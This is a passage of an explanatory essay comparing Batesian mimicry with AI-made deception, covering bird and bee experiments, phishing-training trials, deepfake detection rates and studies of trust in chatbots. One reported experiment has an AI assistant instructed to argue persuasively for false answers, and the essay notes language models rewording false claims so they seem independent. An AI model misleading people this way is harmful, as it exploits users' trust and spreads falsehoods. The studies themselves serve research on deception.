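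The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because 38 per cent is an average over 18 months. In the first three months of 2016, just before and during the start of the Costa Rican test, the team recorded 12 mimics and one butterfly of the species they imitate. Mimics may therefore have made up about nine in ten of the look-alikes the birds had recently met, which is close to the condition in which Brower's mimics also lost their protection. Thirteen butterflies are too few for a reliable estimate, but the 18-month average may not reflect the birds' recent encounters either.

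The Costa Rican result also differs from Brower's in how the mimics failed. Her starlings couldn't see any difference, so they couldn't lose their fear of mimics without losing their fear of everything with a green band. The Costa Rican birds attacked the mimic almost twice as often as the imitated species, which suggests that they had learned to use a slight difference in the white of the wings. In signal detection terms, their discrimination was above zero, and the imitated species kept much of its protection even though its mimic was common.

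### How long a warning lasts

If mimics are common today but were rare last month, a predator could respond to their current numbers or their past ones. In *Is temporal synchrony necessary for effective Batesian mimicry?*, Robinson, Novick and colleagues (2025) tested this in Massachusetts with 7,500 replicas of the toxic pipevine swallowtail and its harmless mimic, the red-spotted purple. The site is about 160 kilometres north of the swallowtail's usual range, so the local birds were unlikely to know its warning colours beforehand.

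On three stretches of forest, the team first put out swallowtail replicas coated in Bitrex, an extremely bitter but non-toxic compound, and removed them after four days. They put out replicas of the mimic one, two or four weeks after the swallowtails first appeared. On a fourth stretch, they put out both at once. The team expected the one-week delay to protect mimics best, because the birds would have learned the warning from bitter butterflies alone and would still remember it. Instead, the mimics were protected only where birds met the swallowtail replicas at the same time.

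Robinson and colleagues take this to mean that predators rely on current information more than on past lessons. They tested each delay in only one stretch of forest, so differences between places could have contributed to the result, though edible replicas at every site helped control for that. If the finding holds up, learned wariness can fade within days of the last bad experience. A burst of scams would then leave people cautious for only a short time, although people, unlike birds, can remind one another of the danger.

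Kingsnakes in the North Carolina Sandhills came to look more like coral snakes between the 1970s and the 2010s, although theory says that their mimicry should have decayed. Coral snakes were always rare there, and collectors have found none since 1960, so practically every ringed snake a predator meets is harmless. *Rapid evolution of mimicry following local model extinction* (Akcali and Pfennig, 2014) compared the amounts of red and black along the backs of 27 kingsnakes collected there over those four decades with those of five coral snakes caught before the species vanished.

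The team ran the same comparison on 23 kingsnakes from the Florida panhandle, where coral snakes are still common, and on 82 corn snakes from the Sandhills, which have red and black blotches but don't mimic anything. Neither group changed significantly. That makes a general cause, such as a change in the local light or habitat, less likely. Still, the year of collection accounted for only about a fifth of the variation among the Sandhills kingsnakes, and the standard for a perfect copy was based on only five coral snakes.

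Akcali and Pfennig explain the change by the two possible losses in the payoff rule. A predator that passes up a kingsnake loses one meal, while one that bites a coral snake could die. Few generations of predators have passed since the danger disappeared, so predators are still cautious. But earlier field experiments in the same region showed that they avoid replicas with accurate patterns and attack poor ones, so natural selection keeps removing the kingsnakes that least resemble coral snakes. Akcali and Pfennig call this "evolutionary momentum" and expect it to end eventually.

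As the share of mimics rises, they don't all lose protection equally. Near the edge of the coral snake's range, where coral snakes are rare, only precise mimics still deter predators. In Florida, where coral snakes are common, a rough resemblance may be enough. An average success rate would hide this difference, and it would fall even if the best mimics were as safe as before.

### When predators can tell the difference

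Some begonias have male flowers that offer pollen and roughly similar-looking female flowers that offer nothing. Russell, Kikuchi and colleagues (2020), in *Sensory bias and signal detection trade-offs maintain intersexual floral mimicry*, let bumblebees forage on one of these species, *Begonia odorata*. Bees that had never seen a flower preferred the female ones at first but quickly learned to avoid them. Changing the proportions of male and female flowers made only a marginal difference, both to inexperienced bees and to those that had learned what the flowers offered.

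*Effects of model-mimic frequency on insect visitation and plant reproduction* reports a similar result outdoors for another begonia, *Begonia cucullata*. Honeybees avoided its female flowers whether they were rare or common.

Part of the reason may be that experienced bees could tell the flowers apart. A predator or pollinator that can partly distinguish mimics from models should judge each animal or flower against the payoff threshold separately, rather than judging look-alikes as a group.

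The chance that an animal is harmless depends on both its appearance and the prevalence of mimics. Suppose a bad meal harms a predator as much as a good one benefits it. If mimics are a tenth of the look-alikes, the predator should attack only animals whose appearance is at least nine times as typical of mimics as of the dangerous species. If mimics are nine-tenths, it should avoid only animals whose appearance is more than nine times as typical of the dangerous species as of mimics. The table shows the results of this rule when the appearance of each kind varies along a bell curve.

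| Mimics' share | Attack rate on mimics, hard to tell apart (d′ = 1.5) | Attack rate on dangerous animals, hard to tell apart | Attack rate on mimics, easy to tell apart (d′ = 3) | Attack rate on dangerous animals, easy to tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 1% | 78% | 1% |
| 50% | 77% | 23% | 93% | 7% |
| 90% | 99% | 76% | 99% | 22% |

When mimics are hard to tell apart from the dangerous species they imitate, a rise in mimics from 10 to 90 per cent increases the attack rate on the dangerous species from almost zero to 76 per cent. When predators can tell them apart more easily, the same rise increases it to only 22 per cent. The prevalence of mimics therefore matters less when receivers can distinguish them from honest senders, and imitation harms honest senders less.

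Even so, the rule predicts that prevalence will have some effect unless discrimination is perfect. Russell and colleagues regard their bees as an exception to signal detection theory, and good eyesight alone probably doesn't explain the exception. A bee loses only a moment on an empty flower, so the bees may have had little reason to adjust.

How well a predator discriminates also depends on what kind of animal it is. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) blended 3D images of real flies and wasps into insects that don't exist in nature, and printed them in full colour. Birds learned to detect subtle differences, especially in colour and size, but were less good with pattern and shape. Some invertebrate predators, notably crab spiders and mantises, discriminated less well. A mimic that fails to fool birds might therefore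 still be protected from other predators, such as mantises.

The team also tested whether a mimic can benefit from resembling two dangerous species. Birds first learned that printed copies of two stinging wasps, the common wasp and a solitary species, came with no reward. The team then showed them three blends of the two wasps and four forms that exaggerated the features of one or the other. Resembling both wasps gave the blends no special protection.

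Birds that can't identify a mimic by sight can taste it. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* describes an experiment with wild birds in twelve parks, six in Nanning, China, and six in Kyoto. Researchers injected some mealworms with bitter quinine and others, the mimics, with water. They marked both with the same colour and varied the share of mimics from none to all. Birds most often tasted and then abandoned a mealworm when mimics made up 40 or 60 per cent of the same-coloured mealworms. This fits the earlier calculation for people, in which checking is most worthwhile when fakes are neither very rare nor very common.

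Each city had only one park for each share of mimics, so an unusual park could have distorted the pattern, but both cities showed the same peak. When the team counted only the prey that birds had attacked, however, the pattern held in Kyoto but not in Nanning, where birds dropped bitten prey most often when every look-alike was bitter. Checking also harmed the prey that really were bitter, because a bird that tested a mealworm usually punctured it, pulled off its head or ate part of it. A customer who phones her bank to ask whether a message is real does the bank much less harm.

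### People as the predators

Experiments with large numbers of birds are difficult and raise ethical problems, so biologists often ask people to play the predator in games instead. To support this method, Taylor et al. (2017) cite earlier research which found that people judge the accuracy of mimics much as birds do. The games also resemble the AI case more closely, since the receivers are human and can respond only by learning.

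McGuire and colleagues (2006) showed volunteers computer-generated prey one at a time and asked them to score as highly as possible. Mimics were worth attacking, but the prey they imitated were not. The two kinds differed in a single feature, which varied along overlapping bell curves like those behind the table above. The team then changed the share of mimics and how similar they were to the imitated prey. The volunteers came close to the optimal rule. They rarely attacked prey beyond a certain cut-off in appearance, and that cut-off was roughly where the theory predicted.

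In another version of the game, the prey's appearance evolved under selection much as the theory predicted. So people can adjust their suspicion to the share of fakes, at least when they have only one simple feature to judge.

People do less well when they have to judge prey by two features instead of one. In *An empirical test of 2-dimensional signal detection theory applied to Batesian mimicry*, Kikuchi, Malick and colleagues (2015) had volunteers hunt prey that varied in size, colour or both. The volunteers could use either feature when only one varied. When both varied, signal detection theory described their choices poorly, and they relied on colour more than they should have. Different people also used different strategies, so a group's average could resemble a rule that few of its members followed.

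*Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity* (Kikuchi, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2019) describes another problem caused by variety. Student volunteers saw a grid of 36 prey and could attack up to 18, using two traits to choose. One trait, which might be shape, was always accurate but could take two, four or eight forms. The other, perhaps colour, had only two forms and was accurate 78 per cent of the time.

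The students relied almost entirely on shape when they had two shapes to learn. They used shape less with four, and with eight they relied more on colour, accepting errors they could in principle have avoided. When a few of the eight shapes were much more common than the rest, students used shape more again, mostly by attacking the most common good one and avoiding everything else. Kikuchi and colleagues conclude that predators in a varied community won't necessarily switch to a more reliable sign just because one is available.

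A person online meets many more than eight kinds of message, and no single trait always identifies the deceptive ones. The result suggests that people may rely on a rough cue, such as whether a video looks professionally made, even if a better test exists. If many honest items share that cue, people will come to distrust them along with the fakes.

The students also had help that people seldom get outside a laboratory. During training, each attack immediately produced a smiling face and a chirp for good prey, or a cross and a gong for bad prey. Someone who believes a faked video gets no such signal. A bar on the screen also showed the students' score after each choice, and a bad meal lowered it twice as much as a good one raised it. A voter who believes a false story about a candidate may never see any harm from it, and she would find it hard to say what she would lose by ignoring a true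 one.

The prey were also stable. Within each training round, a shape that meant good food did so throughout, and the proportions didn't change while the students were learning them. Even when McGuire and colleagues let prey evolve, the changes depended on which prey the volunteers attacked and which they spared. A new AI system, however, can change what fakes look like whether or not anyone has caught the old ones. Learning to spot artificial portraits by their extra fingers is of little use once image generators draw hands correctly.

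## Whether people find out they were fooled and get better at spotting fakes

How much human learning can limit AI deception depends on how often people discover they were fooled. How often this happens varies widely between scams, chatbot errors and false news, and even people who find out don't always get better at spotting the next fake.

### How deceptions come to light

An accounts clerk who pays a fraudster posing as a supplier finds out when the real supplier asks for its money. She then knows what the fraud cost and can reread the email that fooled her for signs she missed. Someone who gives £20 to a fake earthquake charity is less likely to find out, because he expects nothing in return and so has no reason to suspect anything afterwards.

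Whether people notice a chatbot's mistake depends heavily on what they asked. A programmer finds out within seconds that the code doesn't run. A gardener who follows bad advice about her dying tomatoes may lose the plants without being able to tell whether the advice was wrong or came too late. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. They add that the results of financial or career advice arrive late and have many possible causes, and that some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

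The delays in this table are rough guesses, but the differences between them are large.

| Deception | What reveals it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice asking for money | Reaching the real person | Hours |
| Email from a false supplier | The real supplier chasing its invoice | Weeks |
| Faulty code from a chatbot | The program failing | Seconds to months |
| Wrong career advice from a chatbot | A bad outcome, which may have other causes | Years, or never |
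| Faked clip of a politician | A correction, if the viewer sees it | Days, or never |

The payoff rule, with its threshold of B/(B + C) for the prevalence of fakes, p, can take account of undiscovered fakes. (B is the gain from an honest message and C the cost of a fake.) Suppose a person discovers only a share r of the fakes she accepts and counts the rest as honest. Fakes then seem to make up only rp of her messages, so she stops when

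p > B/(r(B + C)).

With B = 1 and C = 4, someone who discovers every fake stops when 20 per cent of messages are fake, and someone who discovers half of them stops at 40 per cent. Someone who discovers a fifth or fewer never stops, even if every message is fake.

### Why repetition can raise belief

A claim that nobody corrects can become more believable as it becomes more common. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 study, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to judge plausible statements in three sessions two weeks apart. The students' belief in statements repeated in every session rose each time, whether the statements were true or false. Their belief in new statements stayed about the same. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier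 to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand (2018) found the same effect with fabricated headlines that had circulated on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made people slightly more likely to call it accurate later, even when it was labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. Repetition did not have this effect on absurd claims, such as that the Earth is a perfect square.

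The effect concerns repetition of a single claim, whereas negative frequency dependence concerns how common fakes are among all items of the same kind. A reader who meets a hundred unrelated fakes has many chances to catch one and become warier. Meeting the same uncorrected false claim a hundred times makes the claim more familiar and gives her no new reason to doubt it. Language models make this repetition easy because they can reword a claim endlessly, so that each version looks like a separate person's opinion. Spreading an uncorrected claim further may therefore make each item more likely to deceive, as well as increasing the number of people deceived.

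### How trust in a chatbot falls after errors

When people get prompt feedback, a few bad answers can change their behaviour for a long time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) ran a betting game with 60 questions. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. A simulated AI system answered each one and displayed a confidence level. Participants decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether they were correct.

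The system was normally right 70 per cent of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide to when it was right. For one group, the researchers made answers 11 to 15 all wrong, each shown with at least 70 per cent confidence. The system then behaved normally for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw the run of errors. It also judged the answers less accurately (78 per cent against 89 per cent) and earned less per question after the errors (4.0 cents against 5.2 cents).

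The bets barely recovered. In a follow-up that varied the number of errors, people who had seen five errors bet an average of 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it, while people who had seen none bet 6.6 cents and then 6.8. The effect of a single confident error was too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw nine errors won 118 cents in total, compared with 207 cents for those who saw none. The system was as good after the run of errors as before it, so people lost much of that money by doubting it once it was reliable again.

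The distrust also spread from one topic to another. When the system made confident mistakes only in mathematics or only in trivia, people bet less on both, with average bets of 5.0 cents on the affected topic and 5.4 on the other. People in this game generalised more widely than the stingless bees described earlier, which avoided only the colour of flower that had deceived them. The game took about seven minutes, though, and Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction.

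Feedback can also raise trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people's trust generally grew as they saw a system perform well, but dropped right after relying on it had made their answer worse.

Neither experiment shows what happens when nobody reveals the right answer, but Jones and colleagues tested this. Their participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, on which students averaged about 49 per cent, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was either always right or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant had been very sure of. Half the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and half never did. The table shows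 how often the 203 students who talked with the assistant gave up that correct answer.

| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Participant told the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participant not told | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, a bad record cut the assistant's success by more than two-thirds. Without feedback, the record made no clear difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance.

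Two earlier experiments in the series used a final question that participants had been unsure about, and the assistant argued for the truth in about half the cases. With feedback, 95 per cent of participants adopted the assistant's answer after it had given four correct answers, 80 per cent after a mixed record and 61 per cent after four wrong ones. Negative frequency dependence would predict this decline for a single source, because a source should persuade less the more often it misleads. Without feedback, the figures were 90, 88 and 89 per cent.

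The students who got no feedback still rejected many of the assistant's false claims. On questions they felt confident about, the assistant persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer, but only 48 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Yet they didn't conclude that the assistant was unreliable, perhaps because nobody confirmed that they had been right to disagree.

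Feedback did little to reduce one kind of deception. When an assistant with a perfect record argued for a false answer that participants had no firm view against, it persuaded them 96 per cent of the time. A system that is nearly always right is therefore protected somewhat as a rare mimic is, because users' good experiences with it make its occasional falsehoods more believable.

People also had trouble telling incompetence from deceit. Those who had talked to the always-wrong assistant and received feedback rated the chance that it was making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) almost as high as the chance that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9), even though it was following instructions. In a later experiment with GPT-5, the AI persuaded people in 83 per cent of first disagreements, before it had any track record, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers. Trust in these experiments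 mostly started high and fell as people saw evidence of errors, so people who get no such evidence may keep their high initial trust.

Outside the laboratory, users who notice errors react less sharply than the betting game might suggest. In the survey *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said that experiencing false chatbot answers had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a small loss of trust and 31 per cent a significant one. Some in the last group hadn't known that chatbots could give false answers and probably lost trust when they read an example in the survey.

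Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and America about "banal deception", which is misleading output that involves no intention to deceive and works because people take ordinary, fluent answers at face value. After such an experience, 54.1 per cent kept using ChatGPT as before, 38.6 per cent used it less and 7.3 per cent stopped. The survey included only people who had already noticed misleading answers, so it can't show how many go unnoticed.

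In early 2024 the team interviewed 12 of these users. Eight had cut back on using ChatGPT for the kind of task where it had misled them, and four said they trusted it less. Others started out wary but came to trust it more as they learned what it did well, even though they knew it made errors and checked its answers when the stakes were high. This fits the payoff rule, because someone who finds that a tool saves her hours of work has a larger B and can reasonably tolerate more errors.

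Checking helps only if the user knows enough to check. One user whom Zhan and colleagues interviewed began verifying answers only after she caught an error. Another asked for a list of leading figures in marketing and got a mix of real and invented people. The one participant who said he checked almost every answer, a solicitor, admitted that he would accept an answer as true if it was outside his knowledge. The interviews took place when ChatGPT made more obvious mistakes than current models do. As errors become rarer and subtler, users will have fewer of the experiences that made these people careful.

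### What phishing tests show about feedback

For years, employers have sent their staff fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake and gives advice, a method security specialists call embedded training. This should be a favorable test of whether learning from mistakes protects people, because the feedback arrives within seconds, leaves no doubt about what happened, and concerns an email the person received during ordinary work.

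The best-controlled trial found a small benefit. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight monthly phishing tests in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Employees in the control group who clicked a test link saw an ordinary "page not found" error, so the trial compares people who found out they had been fooled with people who didn't.

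Across all the emails, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email made a much larger difference, as 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for a message about resetting an Outlook password and 30.8 per cent fell for one about a change to holiday policy. In several tests, more than a tenth of every group clicked, including the trained groups.

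The team offers two explanations. First, only staff who clicked got the training, and in a typical month about a tenth did. Second, those who clicked mostly ignored the training page. Over half of the training sessions lasted less than 10 seconds, and users completed only 24 per cent of all sessions.

If the first explanation is right, the 1.7-point average understates how much feedback helped those who received it. The share of staff who had failed at least one test rose from about 10 per cent after the first month to 56 per cent after the eighth. If people who had already failed made up an average of a third of those sent each test email, and only they benefited, their failure rate would have fallen by about 5 points. That would be a real improvement, but much smaller than the difference in failure rates between easy and hard emails.

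The rise to 56 per cent also shows that avoiding several fakes is weak evidence that someone can spot them. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven fakes and clicked on the eighth. Some had presumably recognised the earlier ones, but others may just have been busy or uninterested in the subject.

An earlier trial found that training made employees more likely to fall for fake emails. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half got no training page. The trained half took 2,730 dangerous actions and the untrained half took 2,155, equal to roughly 4.6 and 3.7 per cent of the emails sent to each half.

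Lain and colleagues used a questionnaire to look for the reason. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43 per cent said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. A false sense of security would explain the result, since someone who thinks the IT department catches dangerous emails has less reason to be careful. But only 151 employees completed the questionnaire, and the team doesn't know whether people misread the page or trusted the company's defences too much.

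This trial also gives a rough idea of how often victims notice by themselves that they were fooled. Only 6 per cent of the untrained employees who did something dangerous reported the email straight away. The share who noticed is probably higher, since some may have kept quiet out of embarrassment, but most seem not to have realised.

The type of training might explain part of the disagreement between the trials. In the hospital trial, people who completed an interactive exercise were about 19 per cent less likely to fail later than people who were given the same exercise but didn't finish it. For pages of plain advice, each completed session was associated with an 18.5 per cent higher likelihood of failure. The company's page was mainly advice, with optional quizzes. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because employees chose whether to finish, and only those who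 kept failing could complete several sessions.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 19,341 university employees, who received 17 test emails between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one test clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for people who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between employees, but after adjusting for them, the team estimates that clicking and landing on the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

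The increase was larger when the next email used similar tricks, the opposite of what we would expect if people had learned to recognise them. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a harmless test emboldens people because they click, read a page and suffer no loss, unlike a bird that bites a bitter mealworm and gets a bad taste. Training pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect. However, everyone who clicked saw a training page, so these estimates depend on statistical adjustment rather than a comparison with untrained staff.

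Some programmes report much better results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a company that sent test emails to more than 1,300 employees for a year and gave immediate feedback. The share who fell for the emails dropped from 8.5 per cent in January to 2.8 per cent in August, then averaged 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. The team used random groups and monthly modelling but acknowledged that these didn't rule out every other cause. A drop of this size is hard to interpret because one email can catch 17 times as many people as another. Summer emails that were slightly easier to spot would produce the same pattern.

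The benefit of phishing training may have little to do with its lessons about suspicious links. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up to the company trial, found that training could slightly reduce later failures. According to Ho and colleagues, however, the trained employees in that study did no better than colleagues who only got emails warning of consequences for future failures. A reminder that phishing exists seems to have worked as well as teaching. But the effect of a reminder fades, and a general reminder is more likely to make people suspicious of all emails than better at telling which are fake.

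The hospital trial also found no sign that the required annual security course helped. Employees who had finished it within the past month failed about as often as those who were overdue for it.

### Whether practice helps people spot AI-made media

Most people are only a little better than chance at telling AI-made media from real media. Indicator's *Prevalence, effects, formats, and labeling of AI-generated deceptive content* reports that 12,500 people who took a Microsoft quiz run by Thomas Roca and colleagues judged images correctly 62 per cent of the time. If they were equally good with real and fake images, their score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, compared with 1.5 for the cashier who judged banknotes by feel.

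Fake voices are no easier to spot. In a study from the same collection, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid cloned 220 people's voices. Listeners identified synthetic clips as synthetic about 60 per cent of the time, and they took a real voice and its clone for the same person almost 80 per cent of the time. In another study, 1,200 people judged audio clips with average accuracy between 65 and 81 per cent, depending on which collection the clips came from. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, which pooled 56 papers on deepfakes of all kinds, put average accuracy for video at about 57 per cent.

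All these tests used generators from 2025 or earlier. Today's generators are better, so accuracy on new material is probably lower unless viewers have improved as quickly. In a survey by the security company Malwarebytes, the share of adults who said they could no longer tell real content from AI-made content rose from 66 per cent in 2025 to 85 per cent in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated*. The survey measured confidence rather than skill, so some respondents may have just become more realistic about an ability they never had.

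Practice with feedback can make people much better at spotting fakes. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked people to sort 300 non-fiction articles into human-written and AI-written. People who rarely used language models did little better than chance. But five people who often used them for writing, deciding by majority vote, misclassified only one of the 300 articles. Frequent users get unusually good training without meaning to, because they know for certain that ChatGPT wrote the paragraphs they ask it for.

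Experience without that knowledge seems to do much less. Indicator describes an experiment at the University of Reading in which researchers submitted 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4 to the markers of five psychology courses. The markers flagged four as suspicious. They read student work for a living, but they will seldom find out that an essay they graded well was written by AI.

The five expert readers are a small, self-selected group, so their score shows what practice can achieve, not what most users will reach. Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) tested shorter training, giving volunteers about five minutes of instruction on common flaws in synthetic faces, such as odd hairlines and the wrong number of teeth. Untrained people with ordinary face-recognition skills identified only 31 per cent of the fakes, which is worse than guessing, because the synthetic faces looked more convincing than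 many real ones. Trained people identified 51 per cent. Among "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, training raised the figure from 41 to 64 per cent. These are large gains for five minutes of training, but people with ordinary skills still missed about half of the fakes.

These gains last only as long as the flaws do. The face training used images from StyleGAN3, a generator released in 2021, so its lessons may not carry over to newer systems. Some detection software used to look for the faint colour changes that a heartbeat causes in a real face. In March 2025, researchers showed that high-quality deepfake videos can contain these changes too, according to Indicator.

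Readers of AI text may have more durable signs to rely on. The expert readers noticed words that AI favours, but they also judged how formal, original and clear the writing was. They stayed accurate even when the researchers told a model to avoid the signs these readers relied on. A sense of style built up from hundreds of examples is harder to defeat than a single clue, and it stays current if the reader keeps using new models. Someone who learned the style of a 2024 chatbot and then stopped doesn't have that advantage, and it's unclear how well even the frequent users would do against the models of late 2026.

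### Learning from other people's mistakes

Unlike a hawk, which learns about banded snakes mainly from the ones it attacks, people can also learn from a neighbour's loss, a news report or a warning label. Learning this way may do more to limit deception than learning from their own mistakes.

The company phishing trial tested warnings alongside training. Some employees saw a short notice above each fake email saying that it looked suspicious, and others saw a longer notice that listed reasons. Employees without a notice took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those with the short version and 893 for those with the long one. The notices cut dangerous actions by about two-thirds, far more than any of the training did, and the extra detail made no significant difference. A warning appears on the email itself before the recipient decides what to do, so they don't need to remember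 a lesson or apply it to a new trick.

Warnings would probably have less effect in normal use than they did in this test. The company put the new notices only on its test emails, and not on honest emails that its filter had rated slightly suspicious, so employees could have learned that the notice always meant a fake. A real filter misses some fakes and flags some genuine messages, and people may stop heeding a notice that often appears on genuine ones.

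Someone has to spot a fake before others can be warned about it. Lain and colleagues gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Around 10 per cent of reports of the test emails came within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. The team estimates that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, the first probably within five minutes. The security department could then delete the email from everyone else's inbox. In the last five months of the study, employees' reports pointed to 252 real campaigns, comprising 28,830 emails.

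Reporting can protect people even if most of them don't get better at spotting fakes. Employees were right in 68 per cent of their reports, and software sorted out most of the errors, leaving staff about 1.5 emails a day to examine by hand. As long as a few recipients are alert, the more copies of a fake are sent, the more likely it is that someone will report it. But reporting works best when many people receive much the same message. If a language model writes a different email for every target, a report about one is less help in finding the rest. A call that uses a cloned voice to deceive one mother at home reaches no colleagues who could report it.

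Fact checks do a similar job for public claims, but more slowly. A viewer benefits only if the correction reaches her, and it may reach people who never saw the original. Indicator reports that Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied about 90,000 misleading posts on X that other users had corrected. They found AI-made content in 5 per cent of the posts, and those posts were more likely than the others to go viral. The faster a post spreads, the more people see it before anyone adds a correction. People who ask a chatbot may not hear about a published correction either, since Full Fact found that several chatbots gave misinformation about items it had already checked.

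Other people's stories can also teach a habit that makes spotting fakes unnecessary. One respondent in the Malwarebytes survey described a frightening call in a familiar voice, after which they stopped trusting voice messages straight away. A family that hears such a story can agree on a code word, and a caller who doesn't know it will fail however good the voice clone is. Help Net Security reports that half of the survey's respondents said they had encountered an AI-driven scam in the past year, but relatively few had taken steps of this kind.

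## How judgement shifts when fakes are common

People can react to the spread of fakes without knowing which ones fooled them. A reader who recognises three invented headlines in one morning may doubt the next story too, whether or not it is true. Researchers have tested this by varying the share of false headlines or phishing emails that participants see. In several experiments, this share changed how suspicious people were, but there is much less evidence that it made them better at telling fakes from genuine items.

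### Mostly true and mostly false news feeds

*Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* (Orchinik, 2024) reports a large survey experiment that randomly assigned people to a feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines. People made more mistakes on whichever kind was rarer in their feed and fewer on the more common kind, so those who saw mostly true headlines were more likely to believe a false one, and those who saw mostly false headlines were more likely to disbelieve a true one. One kind of mistake rose as the other fell, as happens when people shift their criterion for judging a headline true, whereas better discrimination would have reduced both.

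People also made their mistakes more quickly on the rarer kind of headline. Orchinik modelled how they reached a judgement and traced the effect to their first intuition, which behaved like a prior probability, meaning the chance a reader gives a headline of being true before considering what it says.

Suppose sensational headlines are twice as common on false stories as on true ones, so that a sensational tone halves the odds that a story is true. A reader whose feed is three-quarters true starts with odds of 3 to 1, which fall to 3 to 2, and she still believes the story. A reader whose feed is three-quarters false starts with odds of 1 to 3, which fall to 1 to 6, and he rejects it. He would also reject a story with a sober headline, even if sober headlines were twice as common on true stories, because his odds would only rise to 2 to 3. The quick mistakes fit this account, since people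 take less time to give an answer they already lean towards than to overturn it.

Orchinik, Martel, Rand and Bhui report the same pattern in *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, which covers a pre-registered experiment and a replication with incentives. The incentives make carelessness a less likely explanation. The team also found that the intuitions persisted to some extent, and Orchinik's thesis describes them spilling over into new environments. Someone who moves from a feed full of fakes to a reliable newspaper may therefore doubt true stories for a while. It's unclear whether the doubt would last minutes or months outside a survey.

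The news most Americans see is overwhelmingly true, so Orchinik argues that believing an occasional falsehood can be a by-product of a sensible habit. The review *Judging Truth* similarly argues that calling claims true more often than false usually works because most information people see is true.

In a second set of experiments, people's judgements changed less. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, showed 2,735 Americans sets of headlines of which 17, 33, 50, 66 or 83 per cent were false. A higher share of false headlines lowered participants' trust in the news but did not change how accurate they thought the headlines were. It also did not change how well they told true headlines from false ones, though it made them more overconfident in their ability to do so.

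In a preprint of the same study, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2023) reported that people rejected more true headlines as the share of false ones rose. The published version drops that finding, so the study is weak evidence that people's criterion for judging individual headlines changed at all. Each participant rated only about 18 headlines, which may be too few to change how people judge a particular story. Neither version found that people got better at telling true headlines from false ones.

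The rise in overconfidence matters because it may discourage checking, which is one of the few ways to improve on a guess. A reader who has just recognised a dozen false headlines may feel skilled at it and see less need to check the next one.

Prevalence can also change the effect of repetition. Repeating a claim usually makes people believe it more. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui argue in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* that this is reasonable when the source is usually right, because such a source is more likely to repeat a truth than to make the same mistake twice. They showed 4,966 people 16 headlines, of which either 12 or 4 were true, and repeated some of them later. Repetition raised belief by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect was about 1.5 points larger when most of the headlines were true. Repeating a falsehood may therefore do little to raise belief in it when readers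 know that its source is unreliable.

The prevalence of fakes may affect what people share less than it affects what they believe. In *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (2024), Butler, Prike and Ecker gave 1,387 people a simulated social media feed in which false headlines made up 50, 20 or 12.5 per cent of posts. They compared how often people shared the same ten false headlines in each feed. Sharing didn't differ significantly between the 20 and 50 per cent feeds, for either false or true headlines.

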